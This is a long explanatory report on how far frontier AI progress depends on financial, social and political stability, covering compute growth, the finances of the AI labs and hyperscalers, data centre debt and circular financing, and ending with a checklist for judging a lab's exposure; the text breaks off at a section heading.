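# How far frontier AI progress depends on financial, social and political stability

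## What it means for AI progress to depend on stability

Frontier AI means the most capable AI models of the day. They are developed by a handful of companies called frontier labs, of which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Training and running these models takes hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, in data centres that can each use as much electricity as a large power station produces. The economist Jason Furman (2026) puts US spending on data centres and the equipment inside them at roughly $840 billion a year, or 2½ percent of GDP, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Investors and lenders supply much of the money, a few factories make the chips, and governments grant the permits. A market crash, a war or a political revolt could interrupt any of these. Some observers expect that AI progress would then slow sharply, while others expect a short delay, or a change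 in which company or country leads.

Compute is computing power, counted in operations, chips or megawatts. Labs use it for experiments, for training new models and for inference, or running finished models for customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that split for five leading developers. Research compute is the part used for experiments and training. Algorithmic progress is improvement in methods that gives the same capability with less compute. Capital expenditure is spending on long-lived assets, here mostly chips, buildings and power equipment. Much of it comes from hyperscalers, which are very large cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Some comes from neoclouds, which are newer companies, such as CoreWeave, that borrow to build AI data centres and rent out the capacity.

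### The argument, premise by premise

The case that instability would slow AI runs as follows:

1. Frontier progress needs fast-growing compute.
2. Fast-growing compute needs outside money, chips, power and permission to build.
3. Each of those needs stable conditions.
4. Therefore disruption slows frontier progress.

The link between AI progress and compute is well supported. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence with advisers from more than 30 countries, names compute, algorithms and data as the three inputs to progress. It estimates that training compute for the most compute-intensive models grows about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gave the same rate in November 2026. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies the time horizon, which is the length of task (measured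 by how long a skilled person needs) that an AI completes at a given success rate. It derives that growth in the time horizon must be proportional to growth in compute. However, its model assumes that algorithmic progress itself comes from investment in compute, so it excludes a "software-only singularity", in which AI keeps improving its own methods on the chips it already has.

That possibility would make the premise false. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that algorithms become two to six times more efficient each year. They give the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but which did better on a range of benchmarks. The example is weaker than it looks, because finding better methods takes experiments, and experiments take compute. Most of AI companies' compute spending already goes to research and development.

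Expanding compute now takes so much money that outside funding seems hard to avoid. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, three times its 2025 figure, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Growth in compute would not depend on outside funding if labs could pay for it from their own sales, or if hyperscalers could pay from theirs. The writer Benjamin Todd points out that hyperscalers' revenues tend not to follow the business cycle, but adds that debt now funds much more of the buildout than it used to. Labs could also keep expanding training for a while without as much new compute. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, a lab whose total compute grows more slowly could still expand its training runs fivefold a year for another year or two by giving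 training a larger share.

AI progress also depends on permission. In *Bubble Politics*, Anton Leicht argues that AI investment depends unusually heavily on government goodwill. Governments have waived licensing and energy rules for the industry, and they are also major customers. If voters and officials lose enthusiasm, investors can no longer be confident that regulators won't intervene. Permission would not constrain progress if builders turned away in one place could simply build in another.

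The premise that AI progress needs stable conditions is the most doubtful one, at least when stated so broadly. The blogger dnhkng argues for a strong version of it in *The Silicon Leash*. Only one company, ASML, makes the lithography machines that print advanced chips, and it relies on more than 5,000 suppliers. Firms further down the chain, such as makers of specialty chemicals, also sell to carmakers and phone companies. If ordinary demand collapsed, some would close product lines that no AI company could quickly pay to restart. But dnhkng concedes that the 2008 financial crisis barely reduced long-term investment in chip factories. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reported that US investment in information processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, while fighting in Iran was pushing up energy prices.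 A shock has to reach lenders, chip factories, power supplies or permitting offices before it can affect AI, and a government that responded to a crisis by paying for data centres itself would break the link between instability and AI progress altogether.

Even if all three premises hold, a disruption may leave only a modest gap in AI progress if it ends within the construction lag, the interval between a decision to fund compute and the release of models that use it. This lag can last several years.

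### Investment as a ceiling

Bengio and colleagues single out funding as the uncertain requirement for continued AI progress. They estimate that a frontier training run costs about $500 million in compute alone and that the next generation will cost $1 billion to $10 billion. Meanwhile, many businesses still struggle to adopt AI. If the investments "fail to generate revenue", they write, companies "may sharply reduce scaling investments". The fivefold annual growth in training compute would then slow substantially, and further gains would depend more on algorithms. They call this a "potential ceiling" on capability progress.

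If training compute grew more slowly while algorithms kept improving at anything like two to six times a year, capability would still rise, but later than the trend implies, so "ceiling" is a slightly misleading word for this mechanism. The length of the delay depends on how much growth the trend would have brought. Five more years of fivefold annual growth would multiply the compute behind the largest models by about 3,000. The chapter's opening summary gives 125-fold by 2030, which is three years of growth at that rate.

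They are less worried about physical limits. Their technical supplement concludes that neither chip production nor energy is likely to stop compute from growing at current rates before 2030, but the conclusion about chips has the condition "if investment is sustained". They call doubt about future investment a major reason that AI capabilities in coming years are uncertain. The OECD's scenarios for the same report also include a significant drop in AI investment among the possible causes of a stall by 2030. None of these findings includes a probability that investment will fall, or an estimate of how far it would have to fall to matter.

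### Distinctions that change the answer

An AI company is exposed to a shock if the shock would cost it money, but AI progress depends on stability only if the shock would slow gains in capability. Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that in autumn 2026 buyers of highly rated corporate bonds had grown cautious about AI-related issuers while bidding eagerly for others. 董's *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了* reported that data centre lenders were demanding better terms but that no major deal had been withdrawn. Developers paid more and kept building, which is clear evidence of exposure but not, so far, of dependence. The Takshashila Institution's *The AI Investment Cycle* (2026) treats whether AI works and whether today's investments pay off as separate questions, and predicts that the infrastructure will outlast the firms funding it. In that case, the chips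 could keep running for a new owner even if shareholders lost everything.

The level of compute is also easy to confuse with its growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If sales held at the past year's total for another year, the installed stock would still grow by about 60 percent, because at that growth rate all sales to date add up to only about 1.7 times the latest year's sales. If sales fell by half, the stock would grow by about 30 percent (ignoring chips that wear out). A severe crash in chip purchases would therefore leave the labs as a group with more compute than before, but they would lose the pace of growth behind past progress, so the effect of a crash should be judged against the trend rather than against today's models.

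Instability can change who leads AI development without slowing the field as a whole. A crash that bankrupted one lab would remove its compute from the field only if nobody else took over its chips. Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* suggests that well-funded, committed companies could buy compute at a steep discount and even speed up their own research. Chatham House's *How an AI bubble bursting could erode US tech dominance* (2025) argues that a burst bubble could benefit China in the long term. Such a shift may matter more than a year's delay to someone worried about which government controls advanced AI. It matters for when a given capability first arrives anywhere only if the new leader is much further behind.

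### The two main positions

Those who expect a sharp slowdown point to AI's unusual need for capital. A reader of Todd's essay on a possible crash in AI stocks argued that compute and algorithms grow exponentially because investment and the number of people joining the field do, and that a crash would break both of those trends. The same reader contrasted this with the iPhone, which a loss of investors would have hurt little because Apple held more than $250 billion in cash in 2017 with no good way to invest it. The *Transformer* article adds that almost none of the existing forecasts for artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of work) allow for a fall in investment, so a crash would probably push them back. One reply to the forum question *How long do AI companies have to achieve significant capability gains* argues that a slowdown would do more damage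 if it started later, after further gains and with more debt in the system, than if it started soon.

Those who expect a crash to cause only a short delay still expect it to do some damage. Leicht, writing soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in 2025, expected valuations to fall, access to compute to tighten and some staff to leave, but thought progress at the main developers was fairly well insulated. Investors had mostly committed the money for the next few years of construction, and arguably "all the compute to build 'AGI' is already in the pipeline". Todd similarly told the worried reader that stocks can crash without investment falling much, and that past spending has already "baked in" a good deal of future compute. If companies cut capital expenditure now, the effects might not appear for a couple of years, and by then new advances might have brought investment back. The reader changed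 their mind on one point, and came to think it less likely that lower investment and weaker capabilities would reinforce each other.

Both sides agree that a deep and lasting fall in compute investment would slow AI, and Todd says so explicitly. They disagree about whether a crash would cause such a fall, which depends on whether funding commitments hold when share prices drop. Debt's share of the funding has grown since Leicht wrote, so it is now less safe to assume that they would hold.

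### The economy's dependence on AI

US economic growth now also depends in good part on AI. Wiseman reported that GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026, with business investment up 12.7 percent. *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* (Baker, 2026) attributed the rise in investment almost entirely to AI and the rise in consumption largely to stock market gains, and concluded that the economy was vulnerable to a collapse of the AI bubble.

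AI spending raises GDP by less than the amount spent, because most of the equipment is imported. The GDP accounts add an imported server as investment and subtract it as an import. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), the economist Menzie Chinn found that the investment and the imports were roughly equal in revised third-quarter data. Furman used the Federal Reserve staff's forecasting model to compare the actual economy with one in which data centre spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend, assuming that imports made up 75 percent of the extra spending. In the model, the buildout alone raised GDP by about 0.3 percent. Adding the stock market boom brought the figure to 0.6 percent and lowered unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points. Run in reverse, the model lowers growth by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter point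 in the next, which is well short of a recession.

Share prices are thus the larger risk. In Econbrowser's *An AI Boom Reversal* (2026), Chinn cites an estimate that US households spend about 2.7 cents of each extra dollar of stock wealth, and that this spending could account for half of the 2 percent growth in consumption in 2025. Chinn thought growth would stay positive after a reversal, other things equal, but warned that a disorderly fall in markets would create uncertainty that also reduces demand. Economists at the University of Hawaiʻi likewise concluded that without the boom the US would be growing more slowly but would not be in recession (UH News, *U.S. would be growing more slowly without AI boom*, 2026). Capital Economics, a forecasting firm, agreed that the US could avoid a recession if demand for AI services stays firm, and saw more danger for economies that make the equipment,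 such as Taiwan and Korea (EconoTimes, *Capital Economics Says AI Pullback Could Slow U.S. Growth Without Recession*, 2026).

Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo gives a higher estimate, crediting AI-related investment with about 1.3 percentage points of recent growth, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Economist Says AI Investment Added 1.3 Percentage Points to U.S. Growth* (2026). Slok's figure is a contribution to the growth rate, whereas Furman's is an effect on the level of GDP after accounting for imports and higher interest rates, so the two conflict less than they seem to. Higher interest rates hold back other spending. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) notes that data centres have squeezed out home building. An end to the boom would free some of those resources.

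If Furman and Chinn are roughly right, an AI bust would not by itself cause a slump deep enough to cripple the hyperscalers' other businesses. Washington would also have less economic reason to rescue the industry than claims that AI is holding up the economy imply. Both conclusions could be wrong if there were a financial panic.

### Judging a disruption

The same fall in share prices can stop a neocloud's next building and leave a cash-rich hyperscaler's plans untouched, so an estimate of delay has to begin with the money. The steps go in this order:

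1. Who pays for the compute, and could they carry on from their own earnings?
2. Which shock is it, and does it reach money, chips, power or permission?
3. How much compute does it remove, compared with the growth that would otherwise have happened?
4. How much time does that loss cost, given the construction lag?
5. How much of the loss can better algorithms, idle chips, other companies or governments replace?

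## Find out who pays for frontier computing power

Money for compute starts with the people and companies that buy AI services. It passes through labs, cloud companies, data center landlords and lenders before it reaches chip makers and builders. Most payers along the way add money from another source. For example, a lab adds investors' cash, Amazon adds profits from its retail and cloud businesses, and a landlord adds borrowed money. A financial shock affects AI development by cutting off one of these sources, so it helps to know what each payer needs to keep paying.

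### Customers and labs

Customers will keep paying as long as AI is worth more to them than it costs. Their numbers have grown very fast: OpenAI has more than 100 million paying users, and Anthropic has 11,900 business customers that each spend over $100,000 a year, up from 950 in September 2025. But most people who use AI pay nothing, and nobody knows how much demand would remain if prices covered the full cost of the computing. The Columbia finance professor Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) raises this question in his lecture slides, *Data Centers*. The research firm Gartner projects that AI revenue through 2030 will fall $4.9 trillion short of what data centre owners need to cover their costs and earn a decent return (Schmedders, 2026, *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis*).

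OpenAI's customers pay for less than half of what it spends. Its revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up nearly 50 percent from the second, while its operating loss grew from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion. That loss excludes another $2.6 billion of share-based pay, according to the Chinese site 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which relays a *Wall Street Journal* report. Even without the share-based pay, OpenAI spent about $2.09 for each dollar it took in, down from $2.50 in the second quarter. But *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) gives a reason to treat the company's growth figures with care: in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier. The $50 billion is roughly what the company expected to spend on compute alone in 2026.

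Anthropic comes much closer to covering its costs from sales. Its third-quarter revenue was $17.0 billion and its operating loss was $567 million, so customers covered about 97 percent of its costs. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links the loss to spending on extra short-term computing capacity. Without that spending Anthropic might have stayed profitable, as it was in the second quarter, but it might also have had less to sell. The two labs' revenues are not strictly comparable because Anthropic counts the full value of sales made through its cloud partners, whereas OpenAI counts only its own share of some such sales, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收首次达到100亿美元* (2026). Anthropic's method makes the company look larger and raises the share of costs that customers seem to cover, because the partners' cut counts as both revenue and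 a cost.

Anthropic's reported net losses are a poor guide to its need for money. It lost $42 billion in 2025, but *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) attributes $34 billion of that to an accounting charge, and *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill* (Almazora, 2026) puts the operating loss at a little over $8 billion. In the first half of 2026 it reported a loss of $80 billion, nearly all because the company's rising value made its convertible notes (loans that turn into shares) more expensive on paper. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) shows that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion of cash over the same six months, and that it spent only $482 million on equipment and property.

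Anthropic is exposed through its commitments to pay for compute in the future, which Rijo puts at $895.4 billion, or about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter pace. Other totals differ, from $518 billion in September reports to Tully's $630 billion in October, because they come from different versions of the listing documents and count different contracts. Tully calculates that Anthropic cannot cancel 70 percent of his total. According to *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026), the company must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Sean reports that the payments fall due only as the cloud companies deliver that capacity, so Anthropic would pay later if a data centre were late.

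Anthropic's customers have made no matching commitment, and Kahn (2026) stresses in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that they can leave at any time. If Anthropic's own commitments fell evenly over ten years, they would cost about $90 billion a year, a third more than it now earns. (Ten years is only an illustration, since its chip leases run for about five years and some of its power contracts for 20.) Anthropic needs sales to keep growing quickly just to meet its existing commitments, which is harder than its near-balanced accounts suggest.

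A flexible contract is also risky, because the supplier can end it too. SpaceX rents Anthropic capacity at its Colossus data centres for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal on 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's listing documents (quoted in Willison 2026). If demand collapsed, the clause would save Anthropic $15 billion a year, but it would also let SpaceX take the compute away in about three months.

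### Stock market listings

Investors have to cover whatever part of a lab's costs its customers do not. Until 2026 they did this through private funding rounds. In November 2026, Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued it at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026). CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026) reported that the sale raised a record $81.3 billion and that the shares rose on their first day. SpaceX had held the record since June, when it initially raised $75 billion.

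Buyers paid more than Anthropic's proposed price range even though companies that supply the AI boom had lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November, by Schmedders's figures. The falling market did not close this source of money, but it may have made investors less generous, since Tully had written in October of an expected valuation of $1.8 trillion to $2.0 trillion and proceeds of about $100 billion.

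Anthropic also received less than the full $81.3 billion, because existing holders sold some of the shares and, as its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains, the company gets nothing from those sales. But it already held $122 billion in cash and short-term investments. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts the sum at $131 billion, out of the $141 billion it had raised. With the new money, Anthropic could run for years at its present losses. If sales stopped growing and it owed the full $90 billion of annual bills in the illustration above on top of its other costs, the money would last perhaps two years.

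*OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that OpenAI has postponed its own listing until 2027 and is seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Its operating losses run at about $44 billion a year. Operating losses differ from cash spending, but if the two were close, OpenAI would need to raise more than half the proceeds of a record-breaking listing every year to cover the shortfall. It can do that while investors expect the company to be worth far more later, but it would have to cut spending quickly if they stopped expecting that.

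### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Labs rent most of their compute, so hyperscalers spend the most on chips and buildings. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) reports that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026, up 84 percent in a year. The proceeds of Anthropic's whole listing would have covered about five weeks of that spending. The four companies plan to spend $720 billion to $740 billion over the full year. Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, but only because outside suppliers delivered capacity late.

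A hyperscaler can keep this up as long as its older businesses bring in cash, its shareholders tolerate the spending, and bond buyers lend it the rest cheaply. The first of those no longer suffices at two of the four. Alphabet's purchases of property and equipment topped $51 billion in the quarter and exceeded the cash from its operations by $9.1 billion. Amazon spent $42.4 billion more than it generated over the 12 months to September, D'Innocenzio (2026), in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*, reported. A year earlier Amazon had been $14.8 billion in surplus. 龙, in *轮番“历史性暴跌”！谷歌的病，亚马逊也得了*, attributes the reversal mainly to a $94.8 billion rise in purchases, which implies that cash from Amazon's operations grew by about $38 billion over the same period. Amazon's business is healthy, in other words, and its spending is growing two and a half times as fast in dollar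 terms. (Some of it goes to robots and satellites.)

Alphabet's shares fell 13 percent, their largest one-day fall ever, after search advertising revenue came in below forecasts. Amazon's fell about 7 percent in late trading. Microsoft reported faster cloud growth with more restrained spending, and its shares fell less than 1 percent. But neither Alphabet nor Amazon cut its spending plans, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said spending would rise substantially again in 2027.

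Bonds pay for much of the capital expenditure that the largest technology companies can't cover from operating cash flow. Until 2024 that cash flow covered most of it, writes the investment scholar Stefan Hepp in Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* The companies sold about $28 billion of bonds a year between 2020 and 2024, about $120 billion in 2025, and more than that in the first half of 2026. Most can afford to borrow. Alphabet's debt was 10.3 percent of its capital and Meta's 27.9 percent, but Oracle's was 83.9 percent, according to City AM's *Big Tech buries billions in AI debt as bubble fears mount*. Oracle, the hyperscaler with the least room to borrow, builds computing capacity for OpenAI, the lab with the largest losses.

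Reported debt understates what these companies have promised to pay. When a hyperscaler signs a lease on an unfinished data centre, the obligation usually stays off its balance sheet until the lease begins. The rating agency Moody's counted about $970 billion of hyperscaler lease commitments, of which $660 billion did not appear on balance sheets. S&P, another rating agency, counted about $675 billion of signed leases that had not yet begun. The $660 billion and $675 billion probably cover much the same leases, so they should not be added together, but either figure exceeds the $520 billion of ordinary hyperscaler bonds in Hepp's count. The leases affect AI progress because they make the spending harder to stop and use up borrowing capacity that later projects will need.

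Neoclouds have no search engine or online shop to fall back on, so they need large customers to sign contracts and lenders to renew their loans. In slides, Van Nieuwerburgh calls neoclouds and similar companies the weakest link in the credit chain. In February 2026 S&P rated Microsoft AAA, its highest grade, and CoreWeave B+, well below investment grade (the agencies' label for borrowers they think unlikely to default). Schmedders reports that Microsoft provided about two-thirds of CoreWeave's revenue in 2025, and that one of CoreWeave's loans lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract behind it. If those customers did not renew, CoreWeave would owe about two years of loan payments without customer contracts to cover them, although Nvidia has promised to buy its unsold capacity.

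### What one campus costs

Behind the cloud companies stand developers, who build data centres and lease them out. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, works out the cost of a campus for training AI that draws 200 megawatts, about as much as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes:

| Part | Calculation | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Building | 200 MW × $11 million | $2.2 billion |
| Substations, transmission and grid connection | | $0.4 billion |
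| Chips, networking and storage | 200 MW × 70% × $40 million | $5.6 billion |
| Total | | $8.2 billion |

He assigns 70 percent of capacity to AI chips, so computing equipment takes about two-thirds of the money. The equipment has a useful life of around five years and costs the owner about $1.1 billion a year to replace, while the building can stand for decades.

Hyperscalers buy most of the equipment with their own money, while developers borrow most of the cost of the building and power supply, often 70 to 80 percent. In this example the debt would come to about $2 billion, which is a quarter of the cost of the whole campus but most of the value of the property that lenders could seize. Average debt across the industry can therefore look safe while individual buildings carry heavy debt. A loss of outside lending would stop construction of the $2.6 billion shell, leaving the hyperscaler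 with nowhere to put $5.6 billion of chips that it could still afford.

Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that building the compute that hyperscalers needed for 2025–2028 would cost $2.9 trillion across the industry, with slightly more than half coming from outside capital. That estimate now looks low, because it averages $725 billion a year and four companies together have already reached that pace in 2026.

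### Meta's Hyperion project

Meta is building Hyperion, a two-gigawatt campus in Louisiana due to open in 2029. Meta owned all of it until October 2025, when it sold 80 percent to funds run by the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. The resulting joint venture, Beignet, raised about $27 billion of debt, equal to 90 percent of the project's roughly $30 billion in assets. The debt stays off Meta's books because Beignet works through special purpose vehicles, separate legal entities that each own one project and carry its debt.

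At Van Nieuwerburgh's prices, the building and power for two gigawatts would cost about $26 billion, and the equipment another $56 billion. The $30 billion therefore seems to cover the building and power, and Meta would still have to raise the larger sum for chips from other sources.

Lenders financing a building that opens in 2029 want decades of steady rent, but Meta wants to be able to leave because nobody knows what AI hardware will need in 2040. As a compromise, Meta has signed five four-year leases running to 2049, and at each renewal it can give up some or all of the campus. If it does, the owners put the property up for sale. If the property sells for less than a guaranteed minimum, which is large enough to repay the bonds, Meta pays the difference.

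Accounting rules let Meta leave both promises off its balance sheet. Meta has to count later leases only if it is likely enough to renew them, and the guarantee only if it will probably have to pay it. Neither is likely enough on its own, although Meta is certain to face one or the other. This arrangement costs Meta extra interest. S&P rated the bonds A+, one notch below Meta itself, and they carry 6.58 percent interest, about 1.2 percentage points more than Meta would pay on ordinary bonds. The difference adds up to about $5.7 billion over the life of the bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh argues that Meta gains more than this by continuing to look like a software company, which investors value more highly than a builder of infrastructure. When he compiled his slides, the stock market valued Meta at about $1.64 trillion, so protecting even 1 percent of that was worth about three times the extra interest.

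Schmedders cites Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate that Hyperion will have $1.12 of cash for each $1 due to lenders. A fall of about 11 percent in cash would remove this margin, which Schmedders calls "wafer-thin". That description would suit a hotel, whose bookings rise and fall every week, better than it suits Hyperion, which has one tenant, Meta, on a fixed lease. Hyperion's cash is more likely to stop in large steps than to drift down by a tenth. Meta also bears the cost of construction delays, and after the first lease starts in 2029, it cannot give up any part of the campus until 2033.

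A crash in 2027 would therefore not affect Hyperion's rent unless Meta itself failed. It would hurt the next project, because lenders would ask for a wider margin or a higher rate. There are signs of how this would happen. S&P lowered its outlook to negative for Meta and for the vehicles behind Hyperion and Meta's El Paso campus. The bond manager Pimco, which had bought about $18 billion of the Hyperion debt, had cut its holding by about half by late October 2026.

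### The savers at the end of the chain

Pimco, like most of the lenders behind data centres, invests other people's savings. Hepp counts about $250 billion of loans tied to particular projects, $60 billion of securities backed by infrastructure and other assets, and $35 billion of loans to specialist compute providers that pledged chips and other assets. He adds his own estimate of about $200 billion of private credit, which is lending by investment funds and insurers instead of banks or public bond markets. Together with the hyperscalers' own bonds, these debts total a little over $1 trillion.

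Private credit funds need pension plans, endowments and wealthy individuals to keep investing in them, and they need old loans repaid before they can comfortably make new ones. Insurers and pension funds mostly hold the safer claims, and they need steady interest and credit ratings that let them keep holding the debt. None of these investors can easily check the whole financing chain, because one tenant's promise to pay may back a pension plan's property, infrastructure and private credit holdings at once.

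Hepp tested how these lenders would fare if AI shares lost $10 trillion to $14 trillion in value, and estimated credit losses of $60 billion to $140 billion, or about 6 to 13 percent of the debt he counted. Private credit funds and their investors would bear most of the permanent losses, and banks would bear relatively little. Because many of these lenders do not depend on short-term borrowing, he expects failed refinancings and delayed projects over a long period rather than a sudden panic. This is mildly reassuring for the wider economy but less so for AI, since a fund can survive a loss on one data centre and still decline to finance another.

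### Rented creditworthiness

OpenAI and Anthropic had no public credit ratings when Van Nieuwerburgh wrote his paper in March 2026, and he judged that they could not have supported large infrastructure loans alone. They relied instead on companies that could. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft or Amazon signs a long lease with a developer, the developer borrows against the hyperscaler's promise to pay, and the hyperscaler sells the compute to the lab. Lenders look mainly at the hyperscaler's finances and hardly at the lab's. Van Nieuwerburgh describes the labs as in effect renting the hyperscalers' balance sheets and credit. The hyperscaler earns a margin but still owes the rent if the lab stops paying.

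Chip makers can also back AI developers' borrowing with their own credit. In June 2026 the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone set up a special purpose vehicle to raise $35 billion for Anthropic's computing. The vehicle buys chips, leases them to Anthropic, and uses the lease payments to service the debt. If Anthropic stopped paying, the vehicle would sell the chips, and Broadcom, which makes them, would cover a shortfall. This guarantee let lenders holding the safest part of the debt charge close to what they would charge Broadcom. Hepp thinks the guarantee is weakest when it is most likely to be needed, because Anthropic would be most likely to stop paying when demand for AI chips had collapsed, and Broadcom's own credit depends on that demand.

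Anthropic may need such help less now that it is listed and has a large cash reserve. By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started. Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026) argues that this commitment lets other companies finance the capacity. Anthropic and its landlords would then be supporting each other's finances. A lab's failure does more harm when its landlords' borrowing depends on the lab's credit, because lenders would have no stronger company to turn to.

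### Circular financing

Circular financing means deals in which a supplier invests in or lends to a customer that then buys the supplier's products. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion in Anthropic and Microsoft up to $5 billion, while Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing from Microsoft's cloud, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft buys Nvidia's chips to provide this computing, so both investors would benefit from Anthropic's commitment, and their money could cover up to half of it. OpenAI's arrangement is less direct. It promised large payments to Oracle, Oracle promised to buy Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia is a partner of OpenAI.

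It has become common for suppliers to finance the AI developers that buy from them. Memory makers Micron, Samsung and SK hynix joined a 2026 funding round in Anthropic that also included $15 billion from hyperscalers, according to an announcement on the website of the Singaporean state fund GIC. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) describes another arrangement, which uses $42 billion of Broadcom notes to pay Anthropic's chip rent. The 9 percent interest is added to the debt instead of being paid in cash as it falls due. If Anthropic drew the full sum at once and repaid nothing for five years, it would owe about $65 billion.

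Critics worry that these deals create sales that would not otherwise exist. A supplier records revenue that it partly funded, its share price rises, and it can then fund more customers. But the suppliers' money is small compared with Anthropic's other resources. Customers paid Anthropic $17.0 billion in a single quarter, and even Broadcom's $42 billion is less than 5 percent of Anthropic's compute commitments. The deals also have an ordinary commercial rationale, since Amazon can judge a lab's demand for chips better than a pension fund can and has other earnings to cover a loss.

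The conditions attached to this funding are more troubling than its circularity. Rijo found that Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that Anthropic can draw on Amazon's credit facility only as Amazon delivers compute, and that the facility closes 30 months after the listing. Such money arrives while sales and construction go well. A lab that missed its targets in a downturn could lose revenue from customers and funding from suppliers at the same time, and the suppliers would lose a buyer.

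### A lab inside a profitable company

Google DeepMind does not have to persuade outside investors to fund it, because it belongs to Alphabet. It needs Alphabet's executives to keep giving it compute, and Alphabet earned $63.3 billion from search advertising in the third quarter of 2026 alone, more than OpenAI's annualised revenue. A rough way to compare the labs is to ask how much each payer would have had to cut in that quarter to live on its own income:

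| Payer | Income | Shortfall | Cut needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alphabet | about $42 billion of operating cash flow | $9.1 billion | about 18% of purchases of property and equipment |
| Anthropic | $17.0 billion of revenue | $0.6 billion | about 3% of operating costs |
| OpenAI | $10.0 billion of revenue | $10.9 billion | about 52% of operating costs, before pay in shares |

Alphabet's row measures cash and the other two measure accounting losses, so only large differences between them are meaningful. OpenAI's difference is large, since without new investors it would have to halve its costs, and compute is the obvious place to start. Alphabet could stop borrowing, cut its purchases by a fifth, and still add more than $40 billion of property and equipment in a quarter. Anthropic's position looks best, but its figures are from before most of its leases began.

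Having a rich parent company changes which risks a lab faces, as well as how exposed it is. An advertising slump would hurt Google DeepMind's funding even if investors remained enthusiastic about AI, but it would barely affect OpenAI's. Google DeepMind also shares Alphabet's chips with paying customers, including Anthropic, which owes Google at least $121.3 billion over the coming years. In a chip shortage, Alphabet would have to choose between supplying its own researchers and fulfilling a contract. If Anthropic failed, Alphabet would lose part of the income that justifies its spending on construction, so even Google DeepMind, the safest of the three labs, is partly exposed to Anthropic's fortunes.

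On these figures, OpenAI is highly exposed to a loss of investor confidence and Google DeepMind is only slightly exposed. Anthropic is somewhere in between, and its exposure will grow each year unless its sales keep pace with its commitments. Such exposure could also give investors and suppliers leverage over a lab's decisions, including those about safety.

### A checklist for any lab

The questions below apply to any lab, and several adapt ones that Hepp suggests investors ask. The first three matter most. A lab can survive a period when it can't raise money from investors if its customers pay most of its costs, or if its parent company can pay the rest from other business. A lab that fails on all three questions will have to cut compute within months of investors withdrawing.

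1. What share of the lab's costs do its customers pay? Leave out paper losses, such as changes in the value of convertible notes.
2. Who pays the remainder, and does that payer earn enough from business unrelated to AI?
3. How long would the lab's cash last if nobody invested again? Use the bills due over the next two or three years, since last quarter's loss may be much smaller.
4. How much must the lab pay for compute that it may not use, and how long have its own customers promised to stay?
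5. Whose credit supports the data centres it rents? A lease signed by Microsoft is safer than one signed by a neocloud with a single large customer.
6. Can a supplier withdraw compute or money at short notice, or if the lab misses a target?
7. Do the loans behind its data centres outlast the contracts that pay for them? If so, the owner will have to find new customers or new lenders, perhaps in a bad year.
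8. Does the same company appear in several of these answers? A supplier that is also an investor, a landlord and a guarantor should count as one source of support.

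## Follow a market shock to data centre construction

A fall in share prices slows data centre construction by making new loans more expensive or leaving new projects without a lender. A data centre whose owner has already borrowed enough to finish it keeps that funding. The effect on AI progress depends on which builders need to borrow soon and whether frontier labs were relying on them for compute.

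### From share prices to building sites

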